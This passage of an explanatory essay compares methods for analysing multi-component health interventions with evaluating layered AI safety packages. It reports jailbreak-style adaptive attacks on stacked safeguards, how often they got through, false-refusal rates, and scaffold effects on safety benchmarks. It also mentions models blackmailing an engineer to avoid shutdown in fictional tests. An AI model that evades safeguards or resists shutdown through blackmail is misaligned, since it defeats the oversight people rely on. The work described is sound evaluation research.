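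The same assumption may have produced a spurious benefit for problem-solving therapy plus an SSRI. The additive model gave an odds ratio of 2.32 (1.52 to 3.53), whereas the standard analysis gave 1.54 (0.66 to 3.59). Only one trial, with 151 participants, had tested the combination. The share of patients who improved on the combination was between the shares for each treatment alone. That isn't the expected result if the effects add up, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

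Rücker and colleagues also proposed a test of additivity, which checks whether the standard analysis fits the data significantly better than the additive one. For the depression trials, the standard analysis did not fit significantly better (P = 0.08), and they concluded that the additive model was good enough. This is rather weak support, because the test often misses interactions. Petropoulou, Rücker and colleagues (2023), in *Model selection for component network meta-analysis in connected and disconnected networks*, simulated sets of 28 trials with known true effects. The test detected the interaction in only 26% to 42% of simulations when the odds ratio for one combination was 1.5 times what additivity predicts, and in 66% to 74% when it was twice the prediction.

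The results were worse for groups of trials that only the additivity assumption connects, as in the example with A, B and C. The test isn't available for these groups, and an automatic procedure for choosing interactions chose the right one in at most 26% of simulations, even when the interaction was strong. Petropoulou and colleagues recommend linking such trials only if there are strong clinical reasons to believe in additivity.

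More trials help only if they test the right combinations. Estimating the interaction between two components requires trials in which some groups get one component without the other, and trials in which one group gets both (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2022, *Bayesian models for aggregate and individual patient data component network meta‐analysis*). If two components always come together, no analysis can separate their effects. Where the evidence is thin, Efthimiou and colleagues suggest including every plausible interaction and shrinking the poorly supported ones towards zero. Experts can also state in advance how likely each interaction is. This is better than ignoring interactions, but with few trials the estimates will depend heavily on the experts' judgement.

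Many analysts assume that the effects of components add up, with no interactions between them. *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, a 2026 review, made this assumption, picked out the components that appeared effective and estimated the effect of combining them. Such a combination may be the most promising one to try, but its estimated effect is a prediction until someone tests it.

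Analysts also have to decide what counts as a component. *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain*, another 2026 review, coded an exercise app with in-person teaching as "digital exercise training" plus "in-person education". Coding exercise, education and digital delivery as three components would have required different assumptions about which effects add together.

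### Twelve components and 4,095 combinations

Even a large set of trials covers few of the possible combinations of components. Konnyu, Grimshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence Synthesis for Complex Interventions Using Meta-Regression Models*, studied programmes to improve diabetes care, using a list of 12 components such as patient education, reminders and case management. Each component can be present or absent, so there are 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible programmes, excluding the one with no components. For the main outcome, HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar), researchers had tested 83 of these combinations, 59 of them in only one trial.

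An earlier review had pooled 120 of the trials and found that the programmes lowered HbA1c by 0.37 percentage points on average, with an I² of 73%. Konnyu and colleagues point out that this compares doing something with doing nothing and doesn't help anyone choose between programmes.

They used meta-regression instead, which predicts the results of trials from their features. In their basic model, the average HbA1c in each group of patients after treatment is

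β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₘXₘ

Each X is 1 if the group received that component and 0 if it did not. Each β is the difference associated with having the component, and β₀ is the expected level with no components. The model needs roughly one number for each component, rather than one for each of the 4,095 combinations. *Emergent approaches to the meta-analysis of multiple heterogeneous complex interventions* (Melendez-Torres, Bonell and Thomas, 2015) notes that the component models from Welton and colleagues are conceptually equivalent to this kind of regression.

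Including all the components at once made a big difference. The table gives the change in HbA1c associated with four of them, in percentage points, where a negative number is an improvement:

| Component | Analysed one at a time | Analysed together |
|---|---|---|
| Team changes | −0.53 | −0.36 |
| Passing patients' information to clinicians | −0.40 | −0.24 |
| Patient education | −0.44 | −0.10 |
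| Case management | −0.42 | +0.03 |

Case management looked as useful as most other components when analysed alone, but less useful when the components were analysed together. If programmes with case management often also reorganise the clinical team, and the reorganisation is what helps, then analysing case management alone attributes that benefit to the wrong component. In the joint analysis, the interval for case management ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a large average benefit is unlikely if the model is right.

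Predicting a package's effect from its components depends on several assumptions. One is that the components' effects add together. Konnyu and colleagues tested interactions between pairs of components and found that every interval included zero, but so many combinations appeared only once that the analysis could have missed important interactions. The model also assumes that a component is broadly the same wherever it occurs. "Case management" is as broad a label here as in other reviews, so an average effect near zero could conceal a useful version and several useless ones. Finally, although each trial randomised its patients, components were not randomly assigned to trials, so trials with team changes may also have had better clinics or different patients. Konnyu and colleagues therefore decline to call the β values causal effects.

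They think the model's main use is prediction. Nobody had tested team changes together with an electronic patient registry and better ways of passing information to clinicians. The model predicts that this programme would lower HbA1c by 0.75 points on average, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.05. For a single new study, the interval runs from 0.03 to 1.51. A health service could reasonably use this prediction to choose which programme to test next, but adopting the programme everywhere on the prediction alone would be risky.

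### Layers that fail together

Outcomes for AI safeguards are usually yes or no, such as whether a harmful request gets past a filter. When any layer can stop a request, an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. If one layer fails on 30% of attacks, another fails on 20%, and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of attacks.

If the layers tend to fail on the same attacks, both fail more often. Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates and ρ the correlation between the failures. The chance that both fail is then exactly

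p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two components have failure rates p₁ and p₂, their joint failure rate is p₁p₂ plus the covariance of their failures. The covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). With failure rates of 0.30 and 0.20 and a correlation of 0.4, the package's failure rate is 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.183, or about 0.13, more than twice what it would be if the failures were independent.

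The extra layer still helps, since the better layer alone would fail on 20% of attacks. In this example the correlation can't exceed about 0.76. At that maximum, the weaker layer, which fails on 30% of attacks, fails on every attack that gets past the better one, so it adds nothing.

Assuming that layers fail independently is like assuming that effects are additive in the health models, because multiplying failure rates is the same as adding their logarithms. A positive correlation between failures is a form of interaction in which the layers partly duplicate each other. This comparison is an inference, though the mathematics is simple.

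### Seven safeguards tested apart and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that people who recommend stacking safeguards often assume, without measuring, that different safeguards make different mistakes. They put seven safeguards around the small model Vicuna-7B and attacked it with an automated method that adapts to the safeguards it faces. They tested 100 harmful requests, with three independent runs of each attack, and an AI judge decided whether each attack succeeded. To measure false refusals, they also sent 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones.

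| Safeguard | What it does | Attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Guard model | A separate AI model checks requests and responses | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several altered copies of a request and takes a majority vote | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity | 0.73 | 0.26 |
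| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same as the other probe, at an earlier stage | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Gives the model an instruction that encourages refusal | 0.75 | 0.39 |

Only the guard model made a large difference to attack success. The perturbation aggregator helped a little, and the other five had no clear effect.

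The question "do these safeguards fail together?" can refer to three different estimands, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each of them:

- *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* is whether attackers can achieve the same harmful goals against each safeguard when they adapt their attack to each one.
- *Prompt-level co-failure* is whether two safeguards fail on the same text. The formula above is about this quantity.
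- *Assembled-stack residual* is how often attackers succeed when they attack all the safeguards at once. This is what a company deploying the package needs to know.

None of these can substitute for another. For example, an attacker might be able to get instructions for fraud past either of two filters, but only by wording the request differently for each. The filters would then share a vulnerable behaviour without failing on the same prompt.

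For behaviours, the correlation between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, leaving out pairs with the guard model, which rarely failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack repeatedly against the model with no safeguards, and the results of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.03, which is well within the uncertainty. Most of the correlation arises because the attack succeeds more easily on some harmful requests than on others. Adjusting for each request's difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards are not independent, but the experiment provides no evidence that any two of them share a particular weakness.

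At the prompt level, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.00 on the same 800 attack prompts because neither blocked any of them, so both passed on the model's own responses. The correlation is therefore not evidence that they have identical blind spots.

### How badly the separate tests predicted the stack

Because the guard model stopped nearly every attack, Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack of the other six safeguards. They predicted its failure rate from the share of behaviours on which all six had failed when tested separately. The prediction was 0.47, but attacks on the stack succeeded on 0.57 of behaviours. The best of the six had a failure rate of 0.65 on its own, so adding the other five achieved less than half of the predicted improvement.

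There are other ways to predict the result from the same data, and they give very different answers:

| Method | Attack success for six layers |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six failure rates | 0.14 |
| Count behaviours on which all six failed separately | 0.47 |
| Start from 0.74 and apply each safeguard's relative effect | 0.64 |
| Attack the assembled stack | 0.57 |

The 0.14 and 0.64 were calculated from the published rates. Multiplying failure rates is so inaccurate because the model itself refused about a quarter of the time, and the calculation counts those refusals again for every layer. Applying relative effects is closest to what the additive health models do. It was more accurate than multiplying failure rates and slightly pessimistic, but one stack isn't enough to show that the method is reliable.

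Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 0.47 and 0.57 to interactions between the safeguards. Part of the gap is probably due to chance, because the attack sometimes fails on a behaviour that it would achieve in another run. For the unprotected model, with a failure rate of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.62, the formula implies that two separate runs would both succeed on only about 67% of behaviours. Counting joint failures would therefore credit two safeguards that do nothing with stopping some attacks. All four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested had gaps of about this size, and none of the pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The method is too optimistic whichever explanation is right.

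The evidence of interaction is much stronger for false refusals, because no attack was involved. The seven-layer stack refused 83% of the harmless requests. The separate tests would have predicted 60%, the share that at least one safeguard refused. No safeguard had refused the other 23 requests by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed think this happened because two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer, which also changes what the remaining safeguards receive. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused all but two.

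If the safeguards refuse the same harmless requests, adding another causes few extra refusals. The safeguards did overlap in the separate tests, where together they refused 60% of harmless requests, rather than the 81% expected if their refusals were independent. But in the assembled stack, interactions between the safeguards added more refusals than this overlap avoided.

All seven layers together let through 2% of attacks, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference well within chance, but false refusals rose from 26% to 83%. On these figures, a developer should deploy the guard model alone, but its failure rate rose from 3% to 19% against another kind of automated attack, which made far fewer attempts. A developer who chose safeguards using only the earlier attack would have been too confident in the guard model.

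Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama 2, with similar results for the six-layer stack. Attacks succeeded on 6.3% of behaviours, compared with a predicted 1.3% and with 5.3% for the best single safeguard. The seven-layer stack had no failures in 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless request. Llama 2 had refused half of those requests without any safeguards.

Both models are small and date from 2023. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards in only one order, and they warn that the same components in a different order are a different system. They also tested only single requests, not longer conversations. The AI judge was also a source of error. One researcher labelled 618 responses by hand, many of them difficult cases, and counted 494 as harmful, while the automated labels marked 402. None of this shows how well the layers in a package such as Fable 5's work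 together. Correlation between the layers' failures would also be hard to measure, because a safeguard that almost never fails produces too few failures to analyse.

### What each part of a training package adds

Developers can also compare components of training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined ways to stop Anthropic's models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

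Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* describes a comparison of training on good responses with and without ethical deliberation. The model initially chose blackmail in 22% of tests. Training on good responses alone reduced the rate to 15%, and training on the same responses with deliberation included reduced it to 3%. Adding deliberation to the good responses therefore accounted for 12 percentage points of the 19-point reduction, but the comparison doesn't show what deliberation would achieve without them.

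ice-ice-bear (2026), a blog, reports that training on a package of documents about Claude's values and stories about admirable AI characters reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. That figure alone can't show whether the documents or the stories caused the drop, just as a trial of diet plus exercise can't separate their effects. The 46-point drop also can't be added to the 19-point drop from the other experiment, because the two started from different rates, and a model that chooses blackmail in 22% of tests can't improve by 65 points.

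The choice of test also affects which component looks best. According to Anthropic's account, reposted by MarketNews, a small set of training examples in which users ask for advice on difficult ethical problems produced the same improvement as a set 28 times as large that closely resembled the blackmail test. Someone who compared the two kinds of training only on that test would have rated them equally. According to the same account, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved more often than later models in very different situations.

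### Factorial and leave-one-out designs

Researchers can measure interactions directly if they choose which combinations to test. In a factorial design, they test every combination of components. Two components require four groups, which receive neither, A, B or both. In the blood pressure example, the results would be 0, −10, −6 and −11. B's effect is −6 without A and −1 with A, so its average effect is −3.5 and the interaction, the difference between the two effects, is +5.

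In a leave-one-out design, researchers test the full package and then remove one component at a time. Removing A makes the result 5 points worse, and removing B makes it 1 point worse. These differences add up to 6, although the package's effect is 11, because each component partly makes up for the other's absence. Testing each component alone overstates the package's effect, because the separate effects add up to 16.

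| Design | Configurations for 7 components | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole package against nothing | 2 | The package's total effect |
| One at a time, plus nothing | 8 | What each component does alone |
| Leave-one-out, plus the whole package | 8 | What each component adds to the others |
| Full factorial | 128 | Every component's effect and every interaction |

Leave-one-out results are easy to misuse when components duplicate each other. If two filters catch exactly the same attacks, removing just one lets no additional attacks through. A developer who concluded that both were useless and removed them would lose all the protection they gave.

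Alotaibi and Ahmed's six-layer stack is the full stack without the guard model, so comparing the two gives one part of a leave-one-out design. Removing the guard model raised attack success from 2% to 57% but hardly changed false refusals, which went from 83% to 82%. Used on its own, however, the guard model raises false refusals from 8% to 26%. Both results are correct, but the leave-one-out result is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to drop a layer from an existing package.

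The number of configurations in a full factorial design doubles with each new component, reaching 128 for seven components. At 300 attempts per configuration, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, that would take 38,400 attempts, compared with 2,400 for leave-one-out. But a factorial design needs fewer attempts per configuration, because every configuration helps to estimate each component's average effect. With 20 attempts each, the total would be 2,560. This would give a fairly precise estimate of each component's average effect, but a poor estimate for any particular combination.

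Testers can also run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. With seven components, 16 of the 128 combinations are enough to separate each component's average effect from the interactions between pairs, if interactions among three or more components are negligible. Those 16 runs don't separate the pairs' interactions from one another, so the testers would need further runs to find out which pair caused an observed interaction.

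Switching a filter on or off is easy, so a developer could send one fixed set of prompts through all 128 configurations. That would measure how the layers handle those prompts, but not how they handle attackers who adapt, which would require a new attack for each configuration. Testing training components takes even more resources, because each combination needs its own training run. A developer who can do only a few runs should probably use them on pairs they have reason to expect will interact, such as the documents about Claude's values and the stories about admirable AIs. Two more runs, one with each component alone, would show whether the model needs both.

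## Does a safety result carry over to another deployment?

Developers often test a model in one deployment and release it in several. The safety package can differ between them, as Fable 5's does between Anthropic's apps and its API (the programming interface for outside developers). Experiments from 2026 show that safety scores often change with the deployment. The reasons vary, and a developer needs to know which one applies to decide what to do.

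### Three explanations for a difference

Suppose testers find that harmful requests succeed 5% of the time in an app and 15% of the time through the API. The gap could come from a difference in the package, its effect or the measurement. A component such as the system prompt may have been active only in the app, the same components may work less well on the requests that developers send, or similar behaviour may have received different scores.

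| Explanation | How to check it | What to do if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The package differed | List the components active in each test | Treat the results as belonging to two packages |
| Its effect differed | Test with and without the package in both deployments | Strengthen the package where it is weak |
| The measurement differed | Score both sets of answers in the same way | Correct the scores before comparing them |

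Testing without the package matters because deployments can also differ in how difficult their requests are to stop. Suppose the package cuts the success rate from 20% to 5% in the app and from 60% to 15% through the API. It stops three quarters of the otherwise successful requests in both places, and the final rates differ only because API users send more difficult requests. Testers who saw only the 5% and the 15% could wrongly conclude that the package is less effective through the API.

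### Six models and three scaffolds

A scaffold is software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. Many AI products use one, but most published safety scores come from putting a question directly to the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether such scores still hold inside a scaffold. Six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2) answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

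- *ReAct* lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- *Multi-agent* has a second copy of the model criticise the draft answer for unsafe, biased or false content, after which the first copy may revise it once.
- *Map-reduce* has the model split the question into sub-questions, which separate calls known as workers answer. A final call combines their answers.

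The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people in short passages, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A sycophancy benchmark tests whether a model sides with the user's stated opinion. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model answers harmless requests and refuses harmful ones. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analyses in advance and scored 60,112 answers as safe or unsafe.

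The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with a multi-agent setup and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

For the two smaller losses, Gringras used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction. The registered plan defined anything within that margin as negligible. Passing this test is more demanding than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because a study is small. Both scaffolds passed, with average losses of 0.8 points. A developer could easily read this as evidence that neither scaffold affects safety.

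### What the averages hid

The multi-agent average combined gains and losses. The critic raised the rate of truthful answers on TruthfulQA by 4.1 points, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer.

Map-reduce had even more varied effects. On the sycophancy questions, its average effect was close to zero, yet two models changed a great deal in opposite directions. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion:

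| Model | Asked directly | With map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Each model answered about 500 questions in each condition, so changes as large as Opus's and Llama's can't be due to chance. The average of +0.4 would badly mislead a company building a map-reduce product on Opus.

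Map-reduce also narrowed the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models, from 38 points when they were asked directly to 16. Perhaps splitting the question weakens whatever made each model more or less sycophantic. Gringras also explored whether some models copy the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did this for about half of the questions, and resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4 copied them for only about a quarter of the questions. This fits the pattern, but Gringras looked for it after seeing the results, and the questions where a model mentions the user's politics may just be harder.

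The pooled loss of 7.3 points also depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and raised the XSTest and OR-Bench score by 8.4. If all four benchmarks counted equally, the average loss would be just under 5 points.

Even the gain on XSTest and OR-Bench is ambiguous, because three quarters of those requests are harmless and a model can raise its score by refusing less. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2's false refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is an improvement, but Llama 4's refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%, which is a decline in safety.

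### The missing answer options

Much of the map-reduce loss seems to have occurred because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. TruthfulQA, BBQ and the sycophancy benchmark are all multiple-choice tests. In a sample of 150 runs, the options appeared in 75 of the questions that the model had to split, but in only 8 of the 423 sub-questions that reached a worker. The workers answered as if the question were open-ended, and the final call, which did see the options, had to choose one based on their answers.

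To test this explanation, Gringras restored the options for every worker on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored, so it recovered about 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. Gringras also told the workers to consider the options, so the recovery may not be due to the options alone.

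Anyone who ran these benchmarks through this scaffold would see the same loss. It is weaker evidence about products, because ordinary users seldom supply a list of answers. But a scaffold that drops answer options might also drop something that matters in use, such as a patient's allergy mentioned at the start of a long request.

"Map-reduce" is also as loose a label as "case management". In a small comparison on 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's version lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a version from LangChain, a widely used toolkit, lowered it by 4. In the LangChain version, workers could see the original question. A safety report that mentioned only "a map-reduce scaffold" could describe either version.

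### Effects that differ between models

Another of Gringras's experiments comes closer to testing a safeguard. It held the number of model calls constant and changed how forcefully the instructions asked the model to check its answer for bias. On 300 BBQ questions, replacing minimal instructions with aggressive ones lowered Opus's accuracy by 1 point, GPT-5.2's by about 10 and Mistral's by nearly 23. Accuracy fell mostly on questions where the passage gave the answer, and the models more often replied to these that they couldn't tell.

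A similar change to instructions about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores for all six models, by 1 to 12 points. These results are descriptive, because Gringras didn't run the statistical tests planned for them. They are still good evidence that the effects differ between models, since every model had the same instructions, questions and scoring. A developer who tested the bias check only on Opus would have thought it almost harmless.

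### How the question is asked

After seeing the map-reduce results, Gringras ran a separate experiment on question format. Five models answered 220 questions, once with answer options and once without. Without the options, they scored 19.6 points higher for sycophancy, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 higher on BBQ. They scored 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test included for comparison, so open-ended questions are not simply easier.

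Including answer options changed which model looked best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% with the options, and Opus led GPT-5.2 by 75.0% to 60.0% without them.

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so these gaps don't show that the models behaved more safely in one format. The judge could be more lenient, the models could disagree with users more readily when no flattering option is listed, or both. Developers would have the same problem if they compared a bare model's multiple-choice score with a judge's score for a finished product, and the gap caused by format and scoring could be larger than the effect of most scaffolds.

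### Limits of the scaffold experiment

Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main tool for building the test software, and Opus was also one of the six models tested. This might have favoured Opus when it answered directly and so exaggerated its drop in score with scaffolds. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small losses from the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Gringras recommends that an independent team repeat the work with software built by a different model.

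Some of the loss also depends on how one counts unreadable answers. The main analysis counted a multiple-choice answer as unsafe if the program couldn't read it. On those benchmarks, Opus lost 14.7 points with map-reduce under this rule and 10.7 when Gringras left the unreadable answers out. Both figures are legitimate, but they estimate different quantities. A user who gets an unreadable answer hasn't received a safe one, but the model hasn't necessarily done anything harmful.

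Gringras excluded Gemini from the sycophancy results after noticing that 2,000 of its answers came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A team that didn't check the model version could have reported a change of model as an effect of the scaffold.

The scaffolds were simple versions without web search, and each had its own internal prompts, so the results describe these particular scaffolds. The benchmarks cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, so they don't show whether a package that stops help with biological weapons would fail inside a scaffold. Gringras thinks that if even these well-understood properties are so sensitive to test conditions, tests for catastrophic risks may be too. That is plausible, but the study doesn't show it, and a classifier that reads every request could be more or less sensitive than the way a model tends to answer.

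### The same model on a website and through an API

Most people use ChatGPT through its website, while most researchers test it through OpenAI's API. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The researchers asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, through both routes, with and without web search. They asked each question three times per condition within one week, which gave 4,812 answers. They added no system prompt of their own, because they wanted to test each route as OpenAI provides it.

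| Benchmark | Web search | Website accuracy | API accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 79.1% | 81.9% |
| BBQ | On | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 85.9% | 88.5% |
| SafetyBench | On | 84.4% | 80.6% |

The differences between the website and the API are small, and on BBQ they could be due to chance. On SafetyBench the API did better without search and the website did better with it. A tester using the API would therefore have underestimated the website's score with search on and overestimated it with search off.

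The API and the website can also have similar average scores but answer the same question differently. On SafetyBench without search, two API answers disagreed 4.3% of the time, two website answers disagreed 8.2% of the time, and an API answer and a website answer disagreed 10.3% of the time. The interface makes a difference, but most of the disagreement would probably occur if somebody asked the same question twice through the same interface. An auditor who compared one answer from each would have attributed a lot of ordinary randomness to the interface.

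The model refused to answer only six times, all on BBQ questions without search. Only one question was refused through both routes, and three of the four questions involved were refused on just one of three tries. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail is useless if users can get past it by asking again. That would be a serious problem for dangerous requests, but BBQ questions are about bias in everyday situations, so these six look more like false refusals. They are also too few to show much about how the two packages handle real misuse.

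The model was nominally the same, so the most natural explanation is a difference in the package. The website may add instructions, moderation or its own way of searching, but the study wasn't designed to separate their effects. It also covers only one company's product in one week, and its questions probably don't trigger most safeguards.

### When the deployment supplies the evidence

A deployment can also change the information a model has when it answers. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm or delay if a doctor acted on them, and the researchers called choosing one a high-risk error. They also counted cases of "dangerous overconfidence", in which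 a model consistently made the same high-risk error when asked a question repeatedly.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Text from a simple search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | | |
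| Evidence written by clinicians | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same evidence plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The multi-step search produced more correct answers than the simple one, but also slightly more high-risk errors and more dangerous overconfidence. A hospital that chose between them on accuracy alone might pick the riskier system. However, the difference was modest on a set of 200 questions, and the high-risk errors were concentrated in a few of them. When the models received only the question, at least 52.9% of them made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. Those 15 must account for about a third or more of all high-risk errors, so a clinic that sees more cases like them would have a much higher rate of these errors with the same system.

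Wind and colleagues report that the deployment condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model family, such as Llama or Qwen, explained 8%. They conclude that safety is a property of the deployment, but the figures support a weaker claim. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the evidence, so two of the six conditions gave the models help that no real system could guarantee. This inflates the share explained by the deployment condition. Nearly half of the variation came from neither factor, including differences between large and small models of the same family.

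How much the deployment matters depends on which deployments researchers compare. The scaffold seems to matter little in Gringras's figures, where it explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But two of the three scaffolds barely changed the average, and nothing in that experiment helped the models as much as the clinicians' evidence did. A scaffold's average effect also leaves out most of what happened on the sycophancy questions, where Llama's gain offset Opus's loss.

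### Safety instructions in English and Japanese

Earlier studies found that safety training often works less well in languages other than English. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports that safety instructions may even do harm in some languages. In the first of four preregistered experiments, Fukui ran 150 simulations in which ten AI agents interacted as a group. He varied how many agents were instructed to behave safely and measured "collective pathology", a composite index of harmful group behaviour.

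As more agents received safety instructions, pathology decreased in English (g = −1.84) but increased in Japanese (g = +0.77). Hedges' g expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations, so the English effect is very large and the Japanese one is fairly large. The evidence for the Japanese effect is much weaker (P = 0.038).

A second experiment, with 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, found the expected benefit in eight languages and no effect or a harmful one in the other eight. Fukui connects the pattern to culture, but its correlation with a measure of how readily a society accepts hierarchy was not statistically significant (P = 0.064). In 80 further simulations with three model families, the English benefit appeared in all three, but the Japanese reversal did not. The reversal therefore depends on the model as well as the language, and it would be wrong to say that safety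 instructions backfire in Japanese in general.

Because this design varies the safeguard within each language, it can reveal a difference in the safeguard's effect, which the comparison of ChatGPT's website and API could not. An apparent difference could still come from measurement, since an index that detects harmful behaviour in English conversations may work differently on Japanese ones. The work also has a single author and studies groups of simulated agents, a very different setting from a person asking a chatbot a question. It justifies testing a package in the languages its users speak, but is a poor basis for predicting the results.

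### Which package did the voting test examine?

Before the US midterm elections, McQue reported for the broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the findings. A consultancy tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

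Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes several components. Training for political balance is part of the model, so it applies everywhere, but the company's system prompt and a banner that directs voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service, are part of Claude.ai. Web search helps only when it is on. An API test could therefore leave out the components most relevant to a question about a registration deadline.

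During the 2024 election, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reported a retest of a few questions on consumer products. Meta AI and Google's Gemini gave stock replies that weren't inaccurate, whereas their APIs had given false information. Anthropic said at the time that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API later.

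The nonprofit's internal comparison is the right kind of evidence against the objection because it is about Claude itself. Its strength depends on details that "comparable" leaves out: how many questions the testers asked, whether search was on in both places, and how large a difference they would still have called comparable. For example, some people would accept hypothetical error rates of 33% through the API and 25% on the web as comparable, but Anthropic probably would not.

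A difference in measurement could explain another apparent conflict. Anthropic reported in April that two Claude models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts, which meant helping with legitimate requests and declining harmful ones. An answer could pass by helping with a legitimate request and still give the wrong deadline, so these figures don't contradict the one-in-three error rate.

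The TurboVote banner appears beside Claude's answer and doesn't change the text, so a tester who scored only the text would find the same error rate with and without the banner. But a voter who followed the link might still get the right deadline when Claude's answer was wrong. To find out whether the package protects voters, testers would also have to measure what people believe or do after using the product.

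## What should a report on an AI safety package specify?

A list of the safeguards that were active in the voting test would have shown whether Anthropic's objection applied. Since 2025, several groups have published standards for reporting AI tests, but most concern what a model can do or how well people perform with its help. A developer reporting a test of the safeguards themselves has to combine parts of several standards and add details of its own.

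### What the existing standards cover

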